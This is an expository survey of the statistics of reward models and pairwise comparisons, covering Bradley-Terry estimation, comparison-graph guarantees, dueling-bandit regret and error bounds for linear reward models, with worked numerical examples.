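# Reward models with shared parameters in ranking and bandit theory: sample complexity and guarantees

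## Rewards, comparisons and bandits: the basic setting

A reward model is a function that scores a piece of text, usually one response to a prompt, with higher scores for better responses. Developers of language models fit it to human judgements of the form "this response is better than that one", then use its scores to train a language model or to choose among a model's outputs. The statistical problem of estimating scores from pairwise comparisons is much older. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the standard solution, which has been used in sport, psychometrics and social choice, to a 1929 paper by Zermelo and a formal treatment by Bradley and Terry in 1952.

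In most of the theory that followed, each competitor has its own unknown value. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, observe that theoretical work on ranking mostly treats the rewards of different actions as uncorrelated. A neural reward model instead computes every score with the same network, so training on a comparison between two responses also changes the scores of responses that nobody compared. Only some of the classical guarantees still hold when parameters are shared in this way.

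### Options and the Bradley-Terry model

An option is anything that a person or a program can score and choose: a tennis player, an item in an online shop, or a prompt together with one response. Its reward, or score, is a real number r(a). The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the probability of a beating b depends on the two rewards in this way:

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function.

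Suppose r(a) = 2 and r(b) = 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so a wins about 73 comparisons in 100. With a difference of 2, a wins about 88 in 100, and with equal rewards each option has an even chance. Elo chess ratings follow the same curve in different units. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) explains that a gap of 400 Elo points means odds of about ten to one, which is a win probability of 91% and a reward difference of about 2.3.

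Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions under which human judgements follow this curve. Each response has a fixed true utility. Each annotator perceives that utility plus a personal bias and picks whichever response then looks better, so the randomness comes from disagreement between annotators. If the difference between an annotator's biases for the two responses follows a logistic distribution across annotators, the result is the Bradley-Terry formula. If it follows a Gaussian distribution, the result is Thurstone's 1927 model.

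The Bradley-Terry model determines all n(n − 1)/2 pairwise win probabilities among n options from n − 1 free numbers. For 130 options, that is 129 numbers instead of 8,385. However, the model cannot represent preferences that run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

### What comparisons can reveal, and the logistic loss

Adding the same constant to every reward does not change the differences between them, so the win probabilities stay the same. Rewards of 2 and 1 predict the same votes as rewards of 102 and 101. Because comparisons depend only on differences, anyone who reports scores has to fix the zero point by convention. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which ranks language models by public vote, sets the first model's score to 0. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (OpenAI, 2022) shifts its reward model so that responses written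 by human labelers have an average reward of 0.

With language models the ambiguity is usually greater, because labelers compare responses to the same prompt, which leaves one free constant for every prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way of training on comparisons without a separate reward model, calls two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt, and notes that equivalent functions imply identical preference probabilities. We therefore cannot use the labels alone to compare a score of 3 on one prompt with a score of 1 on another. A network still outputs both scores, but its structure and training, not the labels, determine the offset between prompts.

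To fit the rewards, one maximises the probability that the model assigns to the observed votes. Taking logarithms and changing the sign turns this into the logistic loss, a sum over all comparisons:

Loss = − Σ log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

When the reward difference is 1, the loss is 0.31 if the vote goes to the higher-scored option and 1.31 if it goes to the other. Each gradient step raises the winner's reward relative to the loser's, with a weight equal to 1 minus the predicted probability of the actual result. In this example, the higher-scored option is predicted to win with probability 73%, so the weight is 0.27 if it wins and 0.73 if it loses.

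The logistic curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at the ends, so a vote gives less information about the size of a reward difference when that difference is large. The slope is 1/4 at a difference of zero. If rewards can range from −5 to 5, differences can reach 10, where the slope is about 1/22,000. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) calculate the reciprocal of this slope in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*. When one option almost always wins, further wins hardly help distinguish a difference of 9 from a difference of 10. Many bounds on learning from comparisons include the smallest slope over the possible differences, here called the curvature constant.

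### Separate values and shared parameters

A model with per-option values has one free parameter for each option and no link between them. A shared-parameter model has a single parameter vector θ that produces the rewards of all options. In the simplest case each option a comes with a feature vector φ(a), a list of d numbers that describes it, and the reward is linear:

r(a) = θ · φ(a).

The Bradley-Terry model then becomes ordinary logistic regression on the difference φ(a) − φ(b). Sports analysts have long used this approach to rate a team before it has played, from facts such as its composition or funding. For text, the features can be an embedding, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a sentence.

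Per-option values are a special case of the linear model in which φ(i) is the one-hot vector with a 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. Then θ · φ(i) is the i-th entry of θ, so each option has its own parameter and d equals the number of options N.

When options share parameters, a vote between two of them can also change the reward of a third. Suppose θ starts at 0 and we take one gradient step of size 1 after a vote for a over b. The predicted probability was one half, so the step adds half of φ(a) − φ(b) to θ. With one-hot features for three options, the reward of a rises to 0.5, that of b falls to −0.5, and that of the third option, c, stays at 0. Now suppose a and b have the feature vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and c resembles a, with the vector (0.8, 0.1). The same vote moves θ to (0.5, −0.5). The rewards of a and b are the same as before, but c now has a reward of 0.35, although nobody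 has compared it with anything. This change is useful generalisation if people who like a also like c, and otherwise it is an error.

A theorem that holds for every linear reward therefore also covers per-option values, with d = N. The converse fails in general, because a proof for per-option values may rely on one-hot vectors being orthogonal, so that evidence about one coordinate does not affect the others. Real features are almost never orthogonal. Fang and colleagues also describe a mixed model, in which each option has its own value plus a linear contribution from its features. Standard reward models for language omit the individual value, so two responses with identical features must receive the same reward, regardless of the votes between them.

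A neural reward model's features are learned during training. *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of Lambert's book on reinforcement learning from human feedback, describes the usual construction. A language model reads the prompt and response, and a small linear layer converts its internal representation at the last token into one number. Training only that layer would give a linear model with fixed features, which is the case Zhu and colleagues analyse. In practice, training usually adjusts the whole network, so a comparison changes both θ and φ.

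### From human comparisons to a trained language model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced InstructGPT, describes a standard version of the procedure. OpenAI's team first fine-tuned GPT-3 on example responses written by human labelers. Labelers then ranked several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team used the logistic loss to fit a reward model with 6 billion parameters to the resulting pairs. In the last stage, the language model wrote responses to prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm used the scores as rewards to make high-scoring responses more probable. A penalty for departing from the earlier fine-tuned model kept the language model's output close to the kind of text on which the reward model had been accurate. The scores can also be used without further training,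 by sampling several responses and returning the one with the highest reward.

### Estimating rewards, predicting comparisons, choosing an option

Theorems about learning from comparisons concern different goals, and achieving one does not guarantee achieving another. Estimation means recovering the rewards, up to a constant that comparisons cannot determine. Prediction means giving the right win probability, or at least the right winner, for a pair not in the data. Choice means finding an option whose true reward is close to the best available, and failure is naturally measured by the reward lost by not taking the best option. In each case, the sample complexity is the number of comparisons needed to reach a stated error with a stated probability.

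To test whether reward models can predict the preferences of new people, OpenAI's team split its labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's preferences with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for labelers who had contributed training data. Both figures are close to the rate at which the training labelers agreed with one another, about 73%. High accuracy of this kind is still a poor guide to the size of the errors on the few responses that may determine a later choice.

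A reward model can identify the best response even when its predictions are wrong. If it doubles every true reward, for example, it may predict a preference of 88% where the truth is 73%, but the best response still ranks first. Sun and colleagues conclude that a reward model only has to preserve the true order, a property they call order consistency, and that any increasing transformation of the true reward will do. This is right for picking the best of several samples, but the result of the penalised training just described also depends on the scale of the rewards. According to the formula in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the ideal result of that training multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If two responses were equally likely at the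 start, their true rewards differ by 1, and β = 1, training on the true rewards yields them in proportions of 73 to 27, while training on the doubled rewards yields 88 to 12.

Choosing a good option can also be harder than estimating the reward parameters. Zhu and colleagues prove that the fitted parameters of a linear reward converge when the error is measured along directions covered by the comparisons. They also construct cases in which choosing the option with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, for any number of comparisons above one. This can happen when very few comparisons provide information about the chosen option.

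### Regret, and who picks the pairs

In a bandit problem, the learner gathers its own data instead of being given a set of comparisons. It chooses among options, called arms, which it must "simultaneously explore and exploit" (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018, in their survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*). *Statistical Consequences of Dueling Bandits* (2021) describes the ordinary version, in which each arm has its own success probability and the learner observes the outcome of the arm it plays. Regret is the expected reward of the best arm minus that of the arm played, summed over rounds. A learner that spends 100 rounds on an arm with success probability 0.5 when the best arm's is 0.7 has a regret of 20.

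In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two options each round and sees only which one wins. Theorists still measure its performance in rewards, although it never observes them. The average regret in a round is the best reward minus the mean of the two chosen rewards, and the weak regret is the best reward minus the larger of the two. If the best option has reward 1 and the learner compares it with an option whose reward is 0.4, the average regret is 0.3 and the weak regret is 0. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024) treats the contextual version, in which one reward function scores all options but the available options change from round to round, as responses do when a new prompt arrives.

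A good learner has sublinear regret, meaning that regret divided by the number of rounds tends to zero. This is difficult to achieve with average regret, because a round adds no regret only when both chosen options are optimal, and a duel between an option and itself is a coin toss that gives no information. Ben Yahmed and colleagues address this by choosing both options together, with a bonus for pairs whose reward difference is still uncertain. The bonus is zero for two identical options.

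Language-model training mostly uses a fixed set of pairs and votes, collected before fitting begins, so the learner cannot request votes on a pair that turns out to matter. The distinction between fixed and sequential data is not perfectly sharp, since OpenAI's team could repeat the cycle with new comparisons on its current best model, though most of its data came from the earlier, supervised model. Sequential collection can also aim at estimation rather than low regret. Chatbot Arena's operators, for example, choose which two models to show next to reduce the uncertainty in the scores.

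### A leaderboard and a reward model

Chatbot Arena is also the example that Sun, Shen and Ton contrast with reward modelling. A visitor to the site types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed language models selected by the platform, and votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports that the platform reveals the models' names only after the vote. The options being compared are whole language models, each with its own single score.

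Sun and colleagues count 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model took part in over 26,000 on average. Chiang and colleagues reported about 240,000 votes on some 50 models in January 2024, so the larger figures presumably come from a later count. By April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put the total above 3 million. Any of these counts is easily large enough to estimate per-option values. According to the theory of comparison graphs, estimating N separate scores requires at least on the order of N log N random comparisons, which is only about 630 for 130 models, ignoring constant factors.

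Reward-model data are very different. The options are prompt-response pairs, and in the typical case that Sun and colleagues describe, N responses get about N/2 comparisons, with each response appearing in one. For 100,000 responses, that is 50,000 comparisons, whereas N log N is over a million. Fitting a separate value to each response would not even give finite estimates. Each compared pair has a single vote, and the logistic loss keeps falling as the winner's reward moves away from the loser's, so the best-fitting difference is infinite. No chain of comparisons connects one compared pair to another, and a new response has no score at all. A shared reward function can connect the responses through their features.

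Some data sets contain more than N/2 comparisons. The InstructGPT labelers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, so each response appears in three to eight comparisons. But each comparison is between responses to the same prompt, and the comparisons for a prompt are so strongly correlated that the reward model overfitted in one pass when OpenAI's team shuffled them all into a single data set.

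## Guarantees when every option has its own value

In classical ranking theory, each of N options has a separate unknown reward. The number of comparisons needed to estimate these rewards depends on which pairs people compare. Theorists describe the choice of pairs with a graph.

### The comparison graph and its Laplacian

The comparison graph has one vertex for each option and an edge between any two options that someone has compared. If the graph has separate pieces, adding a constant to every reward in one piece changes none of the reward differences that the votes measure, so more votes on the same pairs cannot determine how options in different pieces compare. If the graph is connected, a chain of compared pairs links any two options, so the vote probabilities determine every reward once we fix one of them.

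Connected graphs can still differ greatly in how accurately they determine the rewards. Suppose there are m comparisons, and comparison t is between options a and b. Let x_t be the vector of length N with 1 in position a, −1 in position b and 0 elsewhere. The Laplacian of the graph is the matrix

L = (1/m) Σ x_t x_tᵀ.

For any reward vector v, the number vᵀLv is the squared difference between the rewards of two compared options, averaged over all comparisons. The smallest eigenvalue of L is always 0, because adding the same constant to every reward leaves the differences unchanged. The second-smallest eigenvalue, λ₂, is positive exactly when the graph is connected.

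Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, use this matrix to bound the error of maximum likelihood, the method that minimises the logistic loss. They first show that the average squared error in the differences between compared options is at most of order N/m, for every connected graph. If e is the vector of errors in the rewards, shifted so that its entries sum to zero, this average is eᵀLe. It is also at least λ₂ times the sum of the squared entries of e. Dividing by λ₂ therefore gives a bound on the errors in the rewards themselves:

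Expected total squared error ≤ C · N / (λ₂ m).

The constant C grows as the curvature constant shrinks, so the rewards must lie in a known bounded range. Without this bound, the worst-case error is infinite.

Each comparison adds 2/m to the trace of L, so the eigenvalues of L sum to 2. Only N − 1 of them can be nonzero, so λ₂, the smallest of these, is at most 2/(N − 1). On the best graphs, the total squared error is therefore of order N²/m, or N/m per option, and Shah and colleagues prove that no estimator can improve on this order. Comparing all pairs equally often achieves it, as does a star, where every comparison is between one central option and one of the others. On a path, where each option is compared only with its neighbours in a line, the worst-case error is between order N³/m and order N⁴/m. The same range applies when the options are split into two halves, with all pairs compared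 within each half but only one pair compared across them.

The path does badly because errors accumulate along it. With 100 options of equal true reward and 9,900 votes split evenly, each of the 99 edges of a path or star gets 100 votes. The estimated difference across one edge has a standard error of about 0.2. Two outer options of the star are two edges apart, so the standard error of their estimated difference is 0.28. The ends of the path are 99 edges apart, so the standard error is about 2.

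These results also assume that one number per option determines every win probability. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) studies weaker models that assume an underlying order of the options but no formula linking win probabilities to rewards. For these models, a connected graph is not enough to guarantee consistent estimation. It can be impossible if the graph contains a large set of options that nobody compared with each other, such as the outer options of a star.

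### Why random comparisons must number about N log N

If the pairs are chosen deliberately, N − 1 comparisons are enough to connect N options. Random pairs need more, because some options may never be picked. Suppose each pair is compared with probability p. A given option then has no comparisons with probability about e^(−pN), so the expected number of such options is about N e^(−pN). This falls below 1 only when p exceeds log N / N (using natural logarithms), or about (N log N)/2 comparisons in total. For 1,000 options, that is roughly 3,450 comparisons, with each option appearing in about seven. With half as many comparisons, about 32 options would have none.

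The estimates are finite only if, however we split the options into two groups, some option in each group has beaten an option in the other. *Asymptotic Theory of Sparse Bradley–Terry Model* (Han, Ye and colleagues, 2020) restates this condition, which is due to Zermelo and Ford and is stricter than requiring a connected graph. For example, if one option has won all its comparisons, raising its reward always improves the fit, so its estimate is infinite.

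Han and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood estimates every reward consistently when p is at least (log N)³/N and the true rewards stay within a fixed range. The minimum p gives about (N log³ N)/2 comparisons. They simulated equally strong competitors and repeated each setting 1,000 times. With p = log N / N, no run gave finite estimates for any N from 1,000 to 15,000. With p = (log N)³/N, the largest relative error in e^r, where r is the reward, averaged 0.48 for 1,000 competitors and 0.32 for 15,000. These runs took about 330 and 889 comparisons per competitor, so the largest error shrinks slowly.

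According to Fang and colleagues, later proofs removed the two extra logarithms and reduced the requirement to order log N / N, which matches the threshold for connection apart from a constant. One of these proofs, in *Partial Recovery for Top-k Ranking* (Chen, Gao and Zhang, 2020), shows that plain maximum likelihood estimates every reward to within order √(N log N / m), provided p is at least a sufficiently large constant times log N / N.

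That constant explains why the result does not conflict with the failed simulations. When p is exactly log N / N and all options are equally good, an option wins (log N)/2 comparisons on average, and the chance that it wins none is about 1/√N. Among 1,000 options, we expect about 32 with no wins and another 32 with no losses, so finite estimates are very unlikely. Doubling p reduces both expected counts to about 1.

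### Finding the top k options

Often the aim is to find the best k options, and the exact rewards matter less. A small average error is not enough for this, because the error may be concentrated on the few options near the boundary. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2017), in *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking*, measure the difficulty by the gap Δ between e^r for the k-th option and e^r for the next one, divided by the largest e^r. Identification succeeds if the relative error in every estimate is small compared with Δ. Since the largest error is of order √(N log N / m), this requires

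m of order N log N / Δ².

When the rewards lie in a fixed range, no method can do better by more than a constant factor. For 1,000 options and Δ = 0.1, the formula gives about 690,000 comparisons before multiplying by the constant.

Maximum likelihood with a small penalty on large rewards achieves this order, and so does Rank Centrality, a spectral method that turns the votes into a random walk on the comparison graph. From option i, the walk moves to a compared option j with probability proportional to the share of their comparisons that j won, and otherwise stays at i. With exact win probabilities, the long-run share of time at each option is proportional to e^r, because the flow from i to j then equals the flow back. Rank Centrality estimates these long-run shares from the votes and returns the k options with the largest.

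Chen, Gao and Zhang later compared the constants and found that maximum likelihood has the best possible one, while Rank Centrality needs more comparisons whenever the rewards take more than two values. An earlier experiment found almost no difference between the methods, but it used only two reward values, one for the top group and one for the rest.

### Dueling bandits with K arms

A K-armed dueling bandit has K fixed arms and lasts T rounds. In the usual theory, each pair of arms has its own win probability, which need not come from rewards. The only assumption is that there is a Condorcet winner, an arm that beats every other arm with probability above one half. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the arm with the highest reward, if no other arm ties with it.

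Let Δ_i be the probability that the Condorcet winner beats arm i, minus one half. *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (2013) defines average regret using these gaps instead of reward differences, so regret is measured in win probability. When rewards are close, Δ_i is about a quarter of the reward difference.

To keep regret low, a learner has to rule out each inferior arm by comparing it with another arm. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (2015) derives a lower bound on regret from this requirement. Ruling out arm i by comparing it with the Condorcet winner takes on the order of log T / Δ_i² duels, and each duel adds Δ_i/2 to the regret. Each inferior arm therefore contributes regret of order log T / Δ_i, and the total is the sum of these terms over the inferior arms.

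Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, give an algorithm, Versatile-DB, that matches this order. It runs two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm, one for each side of the duel, and each copy treats a lost duel as a loss of 1. Because the other copy keeps changing its choices, an arm's chance of winning changes over time. Saha and Gaillard therefore use an ordinary algorithm whose guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the losses. When the win probabilities are fixed, the expected regret of Versatile-DB is at most

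Σ (4 log T + 12) / Δ_i, summed over the inferior arms, plus smaller terms.

A second bound, 4√(KT) + 1, does not depend on the gaps and holds even if the win probabilities change from round to round. Earlier algorithms had worse bounds. RUCB, which the 2013 paper introduced, has a bound of order K log T / Δ_min² + K², where Δ_min is the smallest gap.

These bounds depend heavily on the number of arms. Suppose every inferior arm has a gap of 0.1 and the learner plays a million rounds. A learner that never plays the best arm then has a regret of 100,000. With 10 arms, the first bound is about 6,100. With 1,000 arms, the first bound is about 670,000 and the second about 126,000, so neither guarantees that the learner does better than one that never plays the best arm.

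In other versions of the problem, the regret or the number of duels also grows with K. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues, 2015) drops the assumption of a Condorcet winner and looks for a Copeland winner, an arm that beats the largest number of others, which always exists. It achieves regret of order K log T. *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (2026) considers a learner that only has to name the Condorcet winner at the end. The learner can rule out an arm by duelling it against any opponent that clearly beats it, which may take far fewer duels than using the Condorcet winner. But it first has to find such an opponent, and if only s of the K arms clearly beat the arm in question, a random search takes about K/s attempts.

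### What the guarantees assume

All these guarantees concern a fixed list of options. Each option also has to take part in enough comparisons of its own.

| Guarantee | Comparisons required | Unknown quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Total squared error of order N/(λ₂m) | A connected graph; repeated votes on the same pair count | One bounded reward per option |
| Every reward accurate, from order N log N random comparisons | Order log N for each option; one vote per pair can be enough | One bounded reward per option |
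| Exact top k, from order N log N / Δ² random comparisons | Order log N / Δ² for each option | One bounded reward per option |
| Dueling-bandit regret of order Σ log T / Δ_i | Repeated duels, of order log T / Δ_i² for arm i | One win probability per pair of arms |

The independence of the parameters matters most for the lower bounds, which apply to the hardest case among all bounded reward vectors, including those in which one option's reward can't be predicted from another's. If the true rewards follow a known pattern, many of those vectors are impossible, and a method that uses the pattern may need fewer comparisons. The upper bounds still hold, but only for methods that fit each reward separately.

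### 1,000 responses in 500 pairs

Reward-model data typically lack the repeated comparisons that the guarantee requires. Suppose labelers see 500 prompts with two responses each and cast one vote per prompt. The comparison graph has 1,000 vertices, one per response, and 500 edges, no two of which share a vertex. Its Laplacian has the eigenvalue 0 with multiplicity 500, so λ₂ = 0 and the error bound is infinite. Each of the 500 zeros corresponds to the free constant for one prompt.

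With one vote per pair, the fitted reward gaps also grow without bound as training continues. If we start with all rewards at 0 and take gradient steps of size 1, the gap within a pair is about 7.6 after 1,000 steps and 14.5 after a million. The size of the gap therefore depends on when training stops, not on how much better the winning response is.

Fang and colleagues mention a penalty on large rewards as a remedy for infinite estimates. The penalty makes the solution finite but adds no information about quality. With a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of squared rewards, every winner gets a reward of 1.06 and every loser gets −1.06. The 500 winners are tied regardless of quality because the fit uses only the original votes. A new response has no score without the penalty and gets a reward of 0 with it, whatever its content.

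More votes on the same pairs would solve only part of the problem. Suppose each pair gets 20 votes and the better response wins each vote with probability 73%. The votes on a pair are then unanimous with probability about 0.2%, so we should expect about one of the 500 gaps to diverge. But the graph is still disconnected, so the 10,000 votes cannot rank responses across prompts. If labelers instead spread 10,000 votes over random pairs drawn from all 1,000 responses, and the responses were similar in quality, the graph would almost certainly be connected and every estimate finite.

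Collecting more comparisons on new prompts does not help either. Fang and colleagues count 160,000 comparisons among 320,000 responses in HH-RLHF, a public data set of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. Doubling the data set with new prompts would also double the number of responses, so the number of unknown rewards would grow as fast as the number of comparisons. In a linear model with a fixed list of features, the number of unknowns would stay the same.

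## Linear rewards: from the number of options to the number of features

In a linear reward model, votes on different responses give evidence about the same d parameters, so no response has to appear in more than one comparison.

### Logistic regression on feature differences

Let x_i = φ(a_i) − φ(b_i) be the feature difference in comparison i, and let y_i be 1 if a_i wins and 0 if b_i wins. With the reward θ · φ(a), the Bradley-Terry model becomes

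P(y_i = 1) = σ(θ · x_i).

This logistic regression has no intercept, because an intercept would favour whichever response came first in the pair. Sun and colleagues trace the approach to Springall, who in 1973 wrote each competitor's score as a linear combination of known covariates. The logistic loss is convex in θ, so any local minimum is global.

A feature with the same value for both responses contributes nothing to x_i. Suppose the features are the length of the response, its number of factual errors and the difficulty of the prompt. Two responses to the same prompt have the same value for difficulty, so a vote between them gives no information about that feature's coefficient.

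### The feature-difference covariance matrix

The matrix that takes over the role of the graph Laplacian is the d × d matrix

S = (1/n) Σ x_i x_iᵀ,

where n is the number of comparisons. For any vector v, vᵀSv is the average of (v · x_i)². If v is the error in the fitted parameters, this is the mean squared error in the reward differences of the compared pairs. Its square root, written ‖v‖_S, is the norm in which the main theorem measures the error.

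With one-hot features, S is the Laplacian L of the comparison graph, as Zhu and colleagues point out. For general features, S = FᵀLF, where F is the N × d matrix whose rows are the options' feature vectors. A direction v in parameter space has no effect on the votes if the rewards Fv are constant within each connected piece of the graph. A model with a separate value for each option can always represent such rewards, but a model with few features may not be able to, even when the graph has many pieces.

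In the earlier example, options a, b and c have the feature vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.1). If all votes compare a with b, every x is (1, −1) and S has rank 1. Adding t to both entries of θ leaves the reward difference between a and b unchanged but changes the difference between a and c by 0.1t. These votes therefore cannot determine how c compares with a, although training still gives c a score. Adding votes on b and c supplies a second direction and makes S invertible, after which a fourth option would need no votes of its own.

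### The maximum-likelihood bound

Zhu and colleagues assume that no feature vector is longer than a known bound and that θ has length at most B. Let θ* be the true parameter vector and θ̂ the one that minimises the logistic loss within this limit. If S is invertible, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_S ≤ (C/γ) √((d + log(1/δ)) / n).

Here C is a universal constant and γ is the curvature constant, the smallest possible slope of the logistic function.

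The proof first shows that the loss curves upwards around θ*. The matrix of second derivatives of the average loss is

(1/n) Σ σ′(θ · x_i) x_i x_iᵀ,

where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. Every slope is at least γ, so this matrix is at least γS in every direction, a property called strong convexity. If we move from θ* by Δ, the loss changes by g · Δ, where g is its gradient at θ*, plus at least a constant times γ‖Δ‖²_S.

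Now let Δ be the estimation error θ̂ − θ*. The loss at θ̂ is no higher than at θ*, so the gradient term must cancel the upward curvature. Up to a constant, this means that γ‖Δ‖²_S is at most |g · Δ|. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, |g · Δ| is at most ‖Δ‖_S multiplied by √(gᵀS⁻¹g). Dividing both sides by γ‖Δ‖_S gives

‖Δ‖_S ≤ constant · √(gᵀS⁻¹g) / γ.

With infinitely many votes the gradient at θ* would be zero, so gᵀS⁻¹g measures the noise in the votes. Let w_i be the result of vote i minus its true probability. These errors are independent and average zero. Let w be the vector of all n errors and X the n × d matrix with rows x_i. Then g = −Xᵀw/n, and substituting this gives

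gᵀS⁻¹g = (1/n) wᵀHw, where H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ.

H projects a vector of length n onto the d-dimensional space spanned by the columns of X. The noise has n components, but only its projection onto this space, which equals Xθ for some θ, affects the estimate. Since no w_i has variance above 1/4, the expected value of gᵀS⁻¹g is at most d/(4n). A concentration inequality adds the term log(1/δ).

At this step d replaces N. With one-hot features, the columns of X span at most N − 1 dimensions, and the argument returns the N/n rate that Shah and colleagues proved for per-option values. With d features, the number of comparisons needed for a root-mean-square error of ε in the compared reward differences is of order

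(d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²ε²),

and N does not appear. According to Zhu and colleagues, a lower-bound argument like that of Shah and colleagues shows that this rate is optimal.

If S is singular, the bound uses S + λI instead, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number, and adds λB² under the square root. In a direction that no comparison covers, the bound then reduces to the limit on the length of θ, up to a constant.

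### 1,000 responses in 500 pairs, with 10 features

If each of the 1,000 responses from the previous section has 10 features, S is a 10 × 10 matrix. It is invertible if 10 of the 500 feature differences are linearly independent. In that case, the win probabilities of the compared pairs determine θ, which determines all reward differences, including those between responses to different prompts and those involving new responses. The comparison graph still has 500 pieces, but it no longer needs to be connected.

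The estimates are also fairly accurate. When the compared responses have similar rewards, the slope is close to 1/4, and the large-sample formula for logistic regression gives a mean squared error of about 4d/n in the compared reward differences. For d = 10 and n = 500, the mean squared error is 0.08, so the typical error is its square root, 0.28. Another 500 prompts would reduce the typical error to 0.2. For the 160,000 comparisons in HH-RLHF and a fixed embedding of 4,096 numbers, the formula gives a typical error of 0.32 if the true reward is linear in the embedding.

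S can still be singular with 500 comparisons. If three of the 10 features describe only the prompt, they are zero in every feature difference, and the rank of S is at most seven. The votes may still determine how two responses to the same prompt compare, because the three features cancel there too, but not how responses to different prompts compare. Similarly, if two features always change together, such as the length of a response in characters and in bytes, the votes determine only their combined effect.

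Even when S is invertible, comparisons across prompts depend on the assumption that the same θ applies to every prompt. If the true reward also contains a separate constant for each prompt, which does not affect same-prompt votes, the fit recovers θ equally well but may misrank responses to different prompts.

If we put no limit on the length of θ, the estimate can be infinite even when S is invertible. As with per-option values, this happens if some θ predicts every vote correctly. With 10 features, such a θ is likely to exist only when there are few votes. Suppose the votes were coin tosses and the feature differences had no special alignment. By Cover's counting theorem, the probability that some θ predicts every vote correctly would then be one half for 20 votes and practically zero for 500.

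*Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (2024) studies how the sample size, the dimension and the length of the true parameter vector affect whether the estimate exists and how accurate it is. A longer vector means larger reward differences, which make votes more predictable from the features. Such votes are easier to fit perfectly, and this can make maximum likelihood perform worse.

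### How the reward range affects the bound

The factor 1/γ can cancel much of the benefit of replacing N with d. The slope of the logistic function at a reward difference z is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is also the Fisher information one vote carries about z. The table shows how quickly this slope falls as z moves away from 0.

| Reward difference | Better option wins | Slope | Votes with the same information as one vote on an even pair |
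|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 38 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 5,500 |

In 1,000 votes, the worse option wins about 7 times if the reward difference is 5 and 2 or 3 times if it is 6, so these two differences are hard to tell apart. Differences of 0 and 1 are easier to tell apart because the corresponding counts are about 500 and 269.

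If feature vectors have length at most ℓ and θ has length at most B, rewards lie between −ℓB and ℓB. Differences can then reach 2ℓB, so

γ = 1 / (2 + e^(2ℓB) + e^(−2ℓB)).

The lemma in Zhu and colleagues states these exponents with ℓB, but its proof uses 2ℓB, which is the correct range. When the range is large, raising the maximum reward difference by 1 multiplies 1/γ by nearly e, or 2.7. The required number of comparisons contains a factor of 1/γ², so it is about 1,400 times larger when differences can reach 5 than when they are near zero.

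Part of this increase comes from the proof, which uses a fixed limit on the size of each error w_i, even though the variance of w_i equals the slope at that pair. Votes on very unequal pairs carry little information but also little noise. A bound that accounts for this needs only one factor of 1/γ. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) quotes such a bound from Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, in which the squared error is of order d log n / (γn). Allowing differences of up to 5 then multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about 38, though the bound has an additional factor of log n.

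Both bounds treat every pair as if it had the smallest possible slope. Suppose there is one feature with a true coefficient of 1, and its values range from 0 to 10 across the options. A vote's information about the coefficient is the squared feature difference times the slope. This is about 0.0045 for the two extreme options and 0.197 for two options one unit apart, or 43 times as much. Votes between neighbouring options can therefore estimate the coefficient well, and that estimate also predicts the large reward difference between the extremes. If most compared pairs are close, the actual error may be much smaller than a bound based on γ.

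Some dependence on the slope is unavoidable when the size of the rewards matters. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) shows that if the slope has no positive lower limit, the votes may not identify the best policy, even with unlimited data. The paper's example is labelers who always choose the option with the higher reward, so we can learn only the order of the rewards from their votes. Suppose the true order is a, b, c, and we must choose between b for certain and an equal chance of a or c. The better choice depends on whether b's reward is closer to a's or c's, which we can't determine from the order alone.

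### Attempts to remove the exponential dependence

A learner that chooses its own comparisons can avoid very unequal pairs. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, apply this idea to training a language model on votes collected during training. They attribute the exponential dependence in earlier bounds to the step that converts an error in win probability into an error in reward by dividing by the slope. If one response in each pair always comes from the original model, the improved model eventually wins almost every vote, so the votes no longer help it choose among good responses.

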